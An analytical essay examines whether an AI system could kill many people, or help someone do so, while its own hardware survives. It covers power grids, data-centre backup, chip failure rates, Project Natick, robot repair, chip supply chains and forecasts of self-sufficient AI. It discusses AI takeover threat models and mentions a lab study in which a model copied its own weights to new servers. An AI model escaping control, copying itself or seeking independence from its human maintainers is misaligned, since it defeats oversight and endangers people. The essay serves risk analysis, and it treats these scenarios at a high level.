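# AI-enabled attacks on people that leave the machines intact: how plausible are they?

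## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computers, which diseases cannot infect. In principle, an AI system could therefore kill large numbers of people, or help someone else do so, without damaging the computers it runs on. The clearest example is an attack with biological agents. Attacks that use radiation or disrupt power, water or communications are others, though some of these would also harm electronics.

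Machines that an attack leaves intact can still stop working. AI hardware depends on its human maintainers, the people who run the power stations, repair the data centres and make the replacement parts. If they all died, the computers would stop before long. Direct damage is harm that an attack does to the chips, buildings or cables themselves. Indirect damage is the failure of undamaged hardware because the people, power or parts it needs are gone.

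### What an AI system is made of

A current AI model is, physically, a very long list of numbers. It is a neural network, a program in which layers of simple processing units pass signals to one another. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training a model means adjusting the weights until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 independent experts, describes a model as one component of a larger AI system. For instance, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and access to the web.

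The weights are stored in files and do nothing until a computer loads them and calculates with them. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that a single chatbot reply takes roughly 100 trillion calculations. Most of these run on graphics processing units (GPUs), specialised chips that each perform trillions of calculations a second.

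Operators pack these chips tightly so that they can exchange data quickly, and this makes AI hardware hard to look after. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard rack from the chip designer Nvidia, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. Racks in ordinary data centres commonly draw a tenth of that. Fans cannot carry away so much heat. To keep the equipment from overheating, a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a loop of water, which releases it outdoors through chillers or cooling towers.

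An intact AI chip can't do anything unless a great deal of other equipment also works. Epoch AI divides a data centre's power use into nested layers. The GPUs sit inside servers, along with ordinary processors, storage and the links between chips. Around the servers is the rest of the computing equipment, such as the switches that connect one server to another, and around that is the building, with its lighting, cooling and electrical losses. To estimate how much electricity the world's AI chips need, Epoch AI multiplies their rated power by 2.5 to allow for everything else, which implies that only 40% of the electricity reaches the chips. Its estimate is about 30 gigawatts for all the chips that the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025.

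Data centres get electricity from the public grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, and usually have diesel generators as backup. Requests and results travel through cables, so a data centre that lost its outside connections could keep computing while it had power but couldn't send the results to anyone.

An AI system that copied itself would still need working computers, and someone to supply them with power, for the copy to run. Copying itself is possible. Anyone can download the weights of an "open-weight" model, and the *International AI Safety Report* mentions a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights that researchers had presented to it as its own to new servers. But those servers were already there, and somebody was supplying them with power.

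Copying protects an AI system against local damage. If a fire destroys one data centre, the same weights can run in another, and AI hardware is fairly spread out. Epoch AI found that the 13 large American data centres it was tracking in late 2025 held only about 15% of the AI computing power delivered to customers worldwide in the preceding years. Copies would help much less if the people who run power grids and data centres around the world were lost, because that would affect every site at once.

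*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that AI can affect the world without a robot body, through computer interfaces, organisations and the people who act on its outputs. It also answers the common objection that AI is "just software" or "has no body" by pointing out that software runs on physical infrastructure. That seems right, but depending on infrastructure also makes an AI system vulnerable. It has no body to infect, but the power lines, pumps and buildings it relies on wear out.

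### Three tests for an attack

It follows that "would the computers survive?" is too vague a question to ask of an attack. Three narrower ones do better:

1. Does the attack damage the hardware directly?
2. Does it remove the people or services that the hardware needs?
3. Can the AI system do without them?

The hardware keeps working only if the attack does it no serious direct damage and either the people and services it depends on remain or it can run without them. People who argue that a machine would outlive its victims often show only that the attack would not damage it directly.

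A fire in a server hall destroys chips but leaves the workforce unharmed, so the remedy is to rebuild. A lethal epidemic leaves every chip intact, but whether the chips still run a year later depends on how many maintainers have survived, where they are, and whether anything else can do their jobs. If robots under AI control already ran the power stations and built the spare parts, the deaths might not affect the machines. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, calls AI systems and machinery "self-sufficient" if they could keep running and multiplying even if every human died.

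Only the question about direct damage comes close to having a yes-or-no answer. An attack might remove a tenth of a workforce or nearly all of it, for a month or permanently, in one country or in every country. Whether machines can do without people also depends on how long they must run, so an answer needs to specify a duration. A data centre with stored fuel might run unattended for a few days, but that isn't long enough for an AI with plans for the next decade.

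A single attack can also do both kinds of damage. Cutting off a region's electricity might burn out some equipment, which would have to be replaced, and leave the rest idle but able to restart when the power returns.

### Three levels of harm

Discussions of AI risk often use words like "catastrophe" for at least three very different outcomes. A mass-casualty event kills very many people but leaves societies working. In a societal collapse, some people survive but lose the institutions and industries that provide food, power and order. Extinction is the death of every human.

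Laws set a much lower bar for "catastrophic" than any of these might suggest. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. That threshold is sensible for deciding what a company must report, but a finding that a model meets it is no evidence that the model could bring down a society.

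Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point: evidence for one form of harm does not by itself establish another. The step from a mass-casualty event to collapse requires an account of why the surviving workers and officials could not keep food and electricity flowing. The step to extinction requires an account of why nobody survives anywhere, although people live all over the planet, depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and can adapt. (The levels need not occur in order, either. Extinction could in theory come without a distinct period of collapse before it.)

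They also put the point as a piece of probability. Let F be some hazardous process in which AI plays a part, and let Q be the probability that humanity avoids extinction if F happens. Then

P(F happens and humanity dies out) = P(F) × (1 − Q).

They offer no numbers, but these invented ones illustrate the formula. If F has a probability of 10%, and there is a 99% chance that some people would survive it, the probability of extinction by this route is 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand. If new evidence then doubles the probability of F, the result doubles to two in a thousand, even though we have learned nothing about Q. Much of the public evidence about AI and weapons bears on P(F), or on some early part of it. An argument for extinction also needs evidence about Q, which concerns things like geography, isolation and food supplies. Tests of AI models reveal very little about these.

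Sienicki and Sienicki use a slightly different classification from the one above. They are interested in permanent outcomes, so they count a collapse only if it is irreversible, and they stress that even one lasting for generations may be recoverable. They also add a separate outcome, the permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen gradually and without any attack. Permanence matters less for the survival of hardware than for the survival of humanity, because even a collapse that people recover from after fifty years would mean fifty years without a working chip industry.

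The gap between collapse and extinction is wide, and a calculation by the physical scientist Michael Vermeer gives an idea of how wide. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article for Scientific American about his team's work at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, points out that a hypothetical pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. He thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. (His team did not conclude that extinction is impossible, only that it would be very hard to bring about.)

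Power grids almost certainly would not survive the same event, even though humanity would. If one person in ten thousand survives, a power station with a staff of a thousand would have, on average, 0.1 workers left. The 800,000 survivors would be scattered across the world, most of them with no relevant training and all of them with more urgent things to do than maintaining a data centre's cooling.

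So AI hardware that depends on people would fail at a level of harm well short of extinction. But an attack could kill millions of people and still leave enough engineers, drivers and technicians to keep the machines running, much as countries have kept their industries going through terrible wars. The claim that an AI system could cause mass death and survive unharmed is therefore easiest to defend for mass-casualty events. It is much harder to defend for societal collapse, because the hardware relies on the services that would disappear. If people went extinct, the hardware could not keep running for long unless the machines were already self-sufficient.

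### Attacks by machines and attacks by people

An autonomous attack is one that an AI system chooses and directs itself. Misuse is an attack that people choose and an AI system helps with. California's statute covers both. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as well as autonomous crimes and evasion of a developer's or user's control. An attack in which a person names the goal and leaves all the planning to the AI system falls between the two, but it still counts as misuse because a person chose it.

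Whether an AI could carry out an autonomous attack is a separate question from whether it would. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, AI systems would escape human control only if they had sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them in harmful ways, and a deployment that gave them access and opportunity. Vermeer's team at RAND asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. One of the four conditions they identified for success was that the AI could keep operating without human support. Whether intact hardware would keep running after an attack is also a question about ability, and it can be answered without deciding what goals, if any, an AI has. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system could do great harm without hostility to anyone, by pursuing a badly specified objective.

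In cases of misuse, people supply the intention, and the AI matters for its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with other available help. Experts are concerned about uplift in biology. In a statement agreed in London in April 2026 and cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety warned that advances in AI are lowering the expertise that biological misuse requires. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Both are reasons to take the danger seriously, but failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than finding it, and an attacker needs more than expertise. The report adds that it remains difficult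 to assess how far material barriers still hold such people back. None of this evidence measures how many people an attack would kill.

The three tests can reveal different things about the two kinds of attack. If an AI system attacked on its own account, to pursue a goal that required it to keep existing, its need for human maintainers would be a problem for its plan. A person who uses an AI system to start an epidemic doesn't have this problem. They may not care whether the system survives, or may not have thought about it, and if every data centre on Earth failed six months later, it would be too late to save anyone.

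## How long AI hardware runs without people

A data centre would probably not last six months without people. If everyone on Earth suddenly vanished, leaving every machine undamaged and switched on, most AI chips would probably lose power within a week, though almost all would still work if power were restored. No real disaster would be so sudden or complete, but the extreme case shows which parts fail first.

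### The public grid

The power would stay on for the first few minutes, because power stations adjust their output automatically as demand rises and falls. Trouble would start when somebody had to move fuel or answer an alarm, and how soon that happened would depend on the type of plant.

Nobody has run this experiment. One of the few detailed estimates comes from Una, an engineer with long experience of power station control rooms, who answered a reader's question about a zombie apocalypse for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. Her figures are for the United States and Canada.

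| Type of plant | Likely running time unattended | What stops it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours | Nobody moves coal or answers alarms |
| Gas, with an added steam stage | A day or two | More moving parts; loss of pipeline pressure |
| Gas, simple turbine | 1 to 3 days | Loss of pipeline pressure |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

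Coal plants would run for the shortest time without people because they need constant attention. At most of them, bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours' supply. An operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. A nuclear reactor can go 500 days between refuellings, so a fault would stop it before it ran out of fuel. A hydroelectric plant has few controls, and the water behind its dam can last for months.

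The grid as a whole would fail well before its hardiest plants. When one large plant shuts down, others have to make up the difference, which can overload the lines that carry their power. Those lines disconnect, the load moves to other lines, and the failure spreads. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), this kind of cascade blacked out about 50 million people in north-eastern America in August 2003, after overheated lines sagged into trees. More than 265 power plants went down within hours, even though operators were trying to save them. Operators managed to cut off one working "island" in western New York and later used it to restart the rest. Una points out that this island would not have existed without people. She guesses that an unattended grid would have scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours and that most of the two countries would be dark within 24.

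That is an engineer's old guess, made when coal supplied 51% of American electricity. Coal supplies far less now, and gas has taken over much of its share, so fewer plants would fail in the first day for lack of a bulldozer driver, but more would depend on pipelines. Gas supplies can fail even when people are looking after them. According to the National Laboratory of the Rockies, an American energy laboratory, the two biggest recent American outages caused by a shortage of electricity came in 2021 and 2022, when extreme cold hit gas supply and gas plants hardest. Wind and solar farms need no fuel, but most disconnect automatically when the surrounding grid loses power. One day still seems a reasonable central estimate, with some places failing in hours and a few near large dams lasting for weeks.

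If the grid failed with no people to restart it, it would stay down. A power station normally draws electricity from the grid to run the pumps, fans and controls it needs to start. After a widespread outage, the restart has to begin at plants that can start without outside power, which engineers call a black start (Department of Energy, 2019). Crews then have to find the damage, fetch parts and reconnect the system piece by piece. This work depends on the crews, stocks of components, supply chains and working communications, according to the National Academies' *Enhancing the Resilience of the Nation's Electricity System* (2017).

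Power plants could run much longer if some staff remain and have warning, as they might in a pandemic. Staff could split the grid into islands and cut off most customers. Una thinks coal plants could then stretch the 45 to 60 days of fuel they keep on hand to six months or more, and nuclear plants could run for about a year before refuelling.

### Backup power and cooling

When the grid fails, batteries in the data centre take over at once. They typically last for minutes, long enough for the diesel generators to start, and both steps happen automatically. Operators commonly store enough fuel for a day or a few days and rely on tankers to bring more. Without tankers, a typical site would lose power within a week.

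An AI system that controlled its own building could make the fuel last several times longer by switching off nine racks in ten. The gain would be less than tenfold because generators are inefficient at low load. A three-day supply might then last two or three weeks.

A cooling failure could stop the chips sooner. Microsoft says data centres on land consume up to 4.8 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, one 100-kilowatt AI rack would use about 11,500 litres a day, and the mains that supply it need powered pumps. Sites with sealed cooling loops and dry chillers use far less water, but they need their own pumps and fans. If the coolant stops moving, the chips heat up within minutes and shut themselves down, which usually prevents damage.

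Cooling rarely causes trouble in a staffed building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a training job that Meta ran on about 32,000 GPUs, in which cooling caused only 0.3% of the unexpected interruptions. But people were cleaning the filters and fixing the leaks, so the figure is weak evidence of how the same pumps would perform after a year of neglect.

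Outside connections would fail at about the same time as the power. Long-distance cables need powered equipment along the route, and its batteries and generators would also run out.

### Generating power on site

The largest new AI data centres may need more power than the existing grid can supply, which is one reason to install gas turbines on site. Information Age's *Meta’s robots threaten data centre jobs* describes a data centre planned for Queensland, with the AI company Anthropic as its main tenant. It will require new generating capacity equivalent to a quarter of the state's power.

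On-site turbines protect a data centre from the collapse of the public grid, which is likely to fail first. They also run well without supervision. Una worked at a plant where simple turbines ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. But the gas still arrives by pipeline, and most gas plants store little or none. The experts she asked expected most pipelines to hold their pressure for one to three days without people, or less if the power to their controls failed. A blackout elsewhere could therefore cut off fuel even to a site with no grid connection. On these figures, on-site gas would keep a data centre running for a few days without people.

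Solar and wind power don't need a fuel pipeline, so a data centre with its own solar farm, and enough batteries to last through nights and cloudy weeks, would be the best candidate for running unattended for months. The solar farm would have to cover far more land than the data centre, and the control system would have to reduce the load when power ran short. The data centre could then run for as long as its equipment lasted, and there is good evidence on that for the chips.

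### How fast the chips fail

The best-known figures come from Meta's paper on Llama 3, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, the training run on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed roughly 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems.

The rate of chip failure has to be estimated from the interruptions, because not every interruption means a dead chip. GPU problems of all kinds accounted for 58.7% of the interruptions, or about 246. Across 16,384 chips, 246 failures in 54 days is equivalent to a failure rate of about 10% a year. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) attributes 30.1% of the interruptions to failures of the GPUs themselves and 17.2% to failures of their memory. Counting only those failures gives a rate of about 8% a year.

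If each chip has a 9% chance of failing in any given year, a middle figure, the fraction still working after *t* years without repairs is 0.91^*t*. After five years, that is about 62%.

An individual chip is fairly robust at this rate, but a job that needs every chip at once can be stopped by a single failure. With 16,384 chips, a 9% annual failure rate means about 1,475 failures a year, or one every six hours. Faults in servers, cables and software shorten the interval to the three hours that Meta saw.

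With power and cooling, the cluster could keep running copies of a trained model for years after it had lost the capacity to train a new one of the same size. Suppose the model fits on one server with eight GPUs, and the cluster has 2,048 such servers. The chance that all eight chips in a server survive five years is 0.62^8, or a little over 2%, which leaves about 47 complete servers. After ten years there would be about one.

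These calculations wrongly assume that nothing else in the server breaks and that old chips are no more likely to fail than new ones. AI Impacts, a research organisation, puts the lifetime of GPUs at about five to seven years, so the ten-year figure is probably too high.

The 9% rate may be too high for newer clusters. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on Meta's 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 for Llama 3, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of the newer interruptions, which implies that about 3% of the chips failed in a year. At that rate, about 85% would last five years. Even this probably overstates the losses, because a chip that interrupts a job may work again after a restart. However, the survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports one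 or two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the BLOOM model, equivalent to between 14% and 27% a year. I would not put much weight on any single number here, but the power would clearly run out within days, long before most chips failed.

Large jobs can also cope with failures better than they used to. Meta found that a job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes. If every chip had to stop during the ten-minute recovery, only 44% of the time would go to useful work. Salpekar and colleagues therefore split the job into replicas, each with thousands of GPUs. When a chip fails, only its replica stops, and it catches up later. This raised the useful share to 80%. Software finds the faulty server and removes it from the job, so no technician has to be there at that moment.

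But the spares run out unless someone repairs the failed servers. Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, used two and a half years of error records from a large AI system called Delta to estimate that bigger systems would need 5% to 20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures. With no repairs and a 9% annual failure rate, a 5% reserve would be gone in about six months and a 20% reserve in about two years. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a model on a smaller cluster, with 60 servers in use and four in reserve, that had hardware trouble almost every week. If each fault had permanently removed a server, the reserve would have lasted about a month.

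Some faults, known as silent data corruption, are harder to handle automatically because the chip keeps running but gives wrong answers. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it was training its Gemini models. On Meta's 32,000 GPUs, numerical faults of this kind caused 37 interruptions, which engineers traced to seven servers. Finding the cause took between several hours and several days. A capable AI system might be able to do this diagnosis itself, since the work is mostly running tests and comparing results.

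### Project Natick

The best test of servers running without maintenance is Microsoft's Project Natick. In June 2018, the company lowered a sealed steel vessel about the size of a shipping container to the seabed off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. It held 864 ordinary data centre servers in dry nitrogen, and nobody could reach them for two years. Microsoft had planned to leave them there for up to five years.

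Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft shelves its underwater data center* reports that six of 855 submerged servers failed (0.7%), against eight of 135 in a comparison group on land (5.9%). The underwater failure rate was about one-eighth of the rate on land. That ratio is rough because the counts are small, but the difference is too large to be due to chance. At the underwater rate, about 98% of the servers would still be working after five years.

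Microsoft's researchers suspected that the servers lasted longer because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to bump into the components. If they are right, technicians cause some of the failures they repair, and an unstaffed server hall might at first have fewer breakdowns than a staffed one.

Natick's failure rate doesn't apply to AI hardware, though. The whole vessel drew 240 kilowatts, about as much as two modern AI racks. *TrainMover* (2024) also cites a finding that GPU servers fail at rates orders of magnitude higher than general cloud servers. At a failure rate of 9% a year per chip, a server with eight GPUs has just over a 50% chance of losing at least one in its first year.

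Natick also relied on people for everything outside the vessel. Its electricity came from the Orkney grid. Microsoft wanted to explore powering later versions from offshore wind or tides with no grid connection, which would have been a closer test of machines running without people, but it ended the project. Microsoft's head of cloud operations, Noelle Walsh, said the experiment had worked but the company was not building underwater data centres anywhere.

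### Robots in the server hall

A data centre on land could replace failed parts if robots did the work of technicians. Many operators already use robots for inspection. Jacobs, in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*, describes four-legged robots that patrol a site in Utah, look for overheating equipment and failing cooling systems, and alert staff when they find a problem. Fortune (2026) reports that their manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, has seen a sharp rise in interest from data centres.

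Repairs are harder, and in 2026 robotic repair is still at the trial stage. Meta has been testing a pair of two-armed robots on network cables in Iowa since June 2025, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on WIRED's reporting. Other robots in its trials restart servers or pull components out and push them back in. The cabling robots are slower than people and work under supervision. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet do the dense cabling in Nvidia's GB300 systems, the kind of hardware an AI data centre most needs to maintain. Even its simpler inventory robots have trouble with corners, and workers have to move some of them between buildings.

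One Meta worker thought that a successful cabling robot could eventually take over up to 80% of the work in some roles, but Helen Oleynikova, who runs a robotics company, told WIRED that there was "no provable working solution" so far. In experiments at Microsoft, one robot arm moved cables out of the way while another plugged a network module into the port behind them. This is progress on a fiddly task, but keeping a building running for a year would take far more.

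Robots that assemble new servers give a rough idea of how reliably robots could do similar work in a data center. Nvidia and the manufacturer Foxconn have trained robots to plug cables into GB300 test equipment, and ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* ("Machines that make machines") puts their success rate at 90% to 95% per connector. At that rate, a robot would connect all the cables in a four-connector unit correctly on the first try 66% to 81% of the time. Nvidia says the technology isn't ready for mass use. A factory is also easier to work in than a live server hall, because the parts arrive in a known position and a person can fix mistakes.

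Progress here could be quick, and there are fairly few jobs to automate inside the building. Information Age cites an analysis that found AI data centres typically employ 15 to 300 people, while Meta expects about 1,000 permanent jobs at Hyperion, its giant site in Louisiana. The grid, gas pipelines, waterworks and factories that make spare parts employ many more. Even if robots could do every job in the server hall, they and the servers would lose power within days if nobody did the jobs outside it.

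## What it takes to replace AI hardware

Even if the power stayed on, an AI system's chips would wear out over several years, and it would need new ones to keep running. Making chips takes far more people, in far more places, than running a data centre. The supply chain includes more than 50 countries, with about 25 directly involved in an average chip, according to a briefing cited in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025).

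### From the server back to the mine

Assembling the server is probably the easiest step. Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, most of them Taiwanese with factories in several countries, mount the circuit boards, connect the cables and cooling pipes, and test the finished servers. If one manufacturer closed, others could take over much of its work, as long as they could still get chips.

A modern AI chip is several pieces of silicon in one package. Logic dies do the calculations, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them supply the data. A packaging plant mounts all of these on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging can't fit enough connections between them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) essentially controls the world's capacity for the packaging process that leading AI chips use. But TSMC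 has had more orders than it can fill, and *AI Ignites Chip Arms Race for Advanced Capacity*, by the market research firm TrendForce, lists SPIL, Amkor and Intel as the companies taking the overflow. So at least four firms can do some version of this work.

Only three companies supply the memory: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three as effectively sold out and predicts that the shortage will last through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

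The logic dies come from a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds chips on a silicon wafer through hundreds of steps of coating, printing and etching. TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the two most advanced processes in wide use, known as 3 nm and 5 nm. Samsung and Intel are the alternatives, but TrendForce (2026) judges both to be behind TSMC at 3 nm. Designers also settle most chip designs one to three years in advance, so they can't switch suppliers quickly. TrendForce expects this dependence on TSMC to be temporary.

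TSMC is building fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, but most of its production is still in Taiwan. Its four largest fabs, all in Taiwan, have roughly three-quarters of its capacity, going by the figures in its annual report for 2025. Chipmaking as a whole is less concentrated. The OECD found that China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States had 87% of the world's wafer capacity in September 2025. The ten largest manufacturers had about half.

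TSMC employs more than 90,000 people, according to TaiwanPlus' *TSMC Average Pay Reaches US$136,000 a Year*, even though its fabs are among the most automated factories in the world. Machines carry wafers between tools, software schedules the work, and image recognition finds defects. People still repair the tools, trace the causes of bad wafers and adjust the process. Automation has already taken much of the routine work, so the remaining jobs are probably harder to automate.

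To print the finest patterns, a fab needs a machine that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030*. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers, and it buys about 80% of its materials and parts from other companies, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*, an unsigned online guide, lists a sole German supplier for the mirrors and another for the laser, and says one laser has 457,329 parts.

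These machines also need skilled people after delivery. ASML keeps engineers near its customers' fabs to deal with faults at any hour. Servicing and upgrading machines already in use earned ASML €8.2 billion in 2025, a quarter of its sales.

The supply of materials is less concentrated. TSMC lists five main suppliers, identified only by letters, for each of five groups: raw wafers, chemicals, printing materials, gases and polishing supplies. The large wafer makers are in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea. Their staff grow crystals of very pure silicon, slice them and polish the slices. A fab can't simply swap one supplier for another, because small impurities ruin chips. TSMC tests and audits what it buys and sends its own specialists to suppliers' factories to train production workers.

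The supply chain goes back to mines and refineries all over the world. Wafer makers need high-purity quartz, mostly for the crucibles in which they melt silicon, and it comes from a few specialised mines. ASML's machines contain rare-earth magnets. China restricted rare-earth exports in 2025, then suspended the restrictions until 10 November 2026. ASML had started preparing in early 2024 and reported no material effect on its customers. Mining companies automate much of their drilling and haulage, but people still maintain the equipment, often in remote places.

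An AI system trying to get by without people would not need all of this at once. It could strip parts from idle machines, which would be plentiful, since ASML alone sold 680 new lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 and 2025. It could also make older kinds of chip, which don't require EUV machines and which many more firms know how to produce. These chips use more electricity per computation, so the system would have to run more slowly or build more power plants. Even a fab that makes older chips needs pure silicon, clean gases, spare parts and someone to repair it.

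### Closure

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group drew up a design for a factory that would land on the Moon and build copies of itself from lunar soil. The first factory, or "seed", would weigh about 100 tonnes. The group's report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, treats closure, the share of its own parts that an industrial system can make, as the central problem. For full closure, the factory must make every kind of part it contains, in sufficient numbers and fast enough to keep up with its growth.

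Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that factories that did not copy themselves could reach 90% to 96% closure. The remaining 4% to 10% would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", so called because the system needs only a little of them but can't do without them. The NASA report's examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. For a machine civilisation on Earth, the hardest parts to make would be the microelectronics that its AI runs on.

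At 96% closure, each new 100-tonne factory needs 4 tonnes of imports. If shipments stopped when 40 tonnes were in stock, the system could build only ten more factories. At 99% closure, the same stock would be enough for 40 factories, and at 99.9%, for 400. A stock of *S* tonnes supports *S*/(1 − *c*) tonnes of new machinery, where *c* is the closure as a fraction of mass. Going from 90% to 99% therefore lets the same stock support ten times as much machinery, but growth still ends unless closure reaches 100%.

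Closure by mass can also be misleading, because the missing parts may be light. Counting kinds of part shows the problem better. Suppose an industrial system needs 1,000 kinds of part, all essential, and existing stocks of each kind it can't make have an independent 90% chance of lasting ten years.

| Share of kinds it can make | Kinds missing | Chance that every stock lasts ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
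| 90% | 100 | 0.003% |
| 97% | 30 | 4% |
| 99% | 10 | 35% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

The numbers are invented, and they are too pessimistic in one respect. A capable AI system would look for substitutes and redesign machines to avoid the parts it lacked. If people were gone, they would also stop using up the stocks, so a 90% chance might be too low for many parts. But none of this would keep the system running indefinitely, and a system that could make 97% of what it needs might look almost independent and still be very likely to fail within ten years.

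### Self-sufficient AI

Ajeya Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI in effect requires closure to eventually reach 100%. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she defined it as a set of AI systems, together with the physical infrastructure they run on, that "could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if everyone on Earth suddenly died. The infrastructure includes the chips, the industries that make and power them, and the robots that build and maintain those industries.

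"Indefinitely" makes this a demanding standard. A solar-powered data centre that ran for a decade and then failed would not meet it. A system that could repair everything but never expand would also fall short, because the standard requires it to make more copies of itself. At first it might do this by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, it would have to mine, manufacture and build. Cotra adds that it would need to find new resources as old ones ran short, and prepare for rare dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

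Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency depends on deployment as well as capability. Suppose an AI system could run every mine, fab and power plant through robots, but people still built and maintained the power plants because nobody had handed over the work. If everyone died suddenly, the system might not have enough robots to take over that work before the grid failed. Cotra would not count it as self-sufficient, although she allows that it might find a creative solution.

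She doesn't expect a long gap between the two. Once AI systems can do every job in their own production, she thinks AI companies, fabs and equipment makers will race to use them. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption by more than a couple of years. She also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential.

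### Ten years or fifty

Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. They explain their reasons in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine.

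Lee bases his forecast largely on having seen robots spread more slowly than expected. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots working well on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. They are much more common now but still far from everywhere, even though, as far as he can tell, they needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of situations correctly a decade ago, but the last 1% took much longer to fix than people expected. Waymo's driverless cars now work, but the company will still need years to build enough of them.

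This is good evidence that factories, repairs and permits take time, but weaker evidence about the software, because both examples began with systems built for a single job. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to develop more as language models did, learning many skills together from broad training, so that a robot could work out how to do an unfamiliar task.

They also disagree about what holds humanoid robots back. Lee points to the hand, because picking something up without crushing it requires exactly the right force, which human hands judge with a great many touch sensors. Cotra suspects that the robots' control software is the bigger limit, and wants to know whether anyone could build a really good hand for $100 million, or whether nobody has found it profitable to try. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, suggested that robots might get round the problem by combining other kinds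 of sensor, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes. Lee granted that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most jobs if people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

Keeping robots in repair may be a greater obstacle than giving them capable hands. Lee contrasts a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts, with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Robots could repair other robots, but they would need spare motors, bearings and chips, so frequent breakdowns would also make closure harder to reach.

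### Counting the robots

Cotra's rough impression is that manufacturers are producing thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, though she agrees that the robots are not very useful yet. Neither she nor Lee gives a measurement of how much work the robots do. The nearest measurements are for single tasks, like the cable-plugging that Nvidia and Foxconn have tried. A better measure for this purpose would be how many hours a robot can work at a varied job before a person has to step in.

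Output could grow quickly if the robots were good enough. If factories made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, total production would pass one million in about 7 years, 10 million in 10, 100 million in 13 and a billion in 17. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which this growth rate would produce within her ten years. Lee speaks of 100 million to a billion, reached in ten to twenty years. Much of their disagreement about scale is therefore about how many robots are needed and when to start counting the years. Lee would start only when a prototype has all the abilities and durability the work requires, and he doesn't think anyone is close.

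The number of working robots also depends on how long each one lasts. If each lasted only a week, the number in service would never exceed one week's output, and reaching a million would take about 13 years. Faster growth could make up for that, but only by using more of the parts and materials that are hardest to supply.

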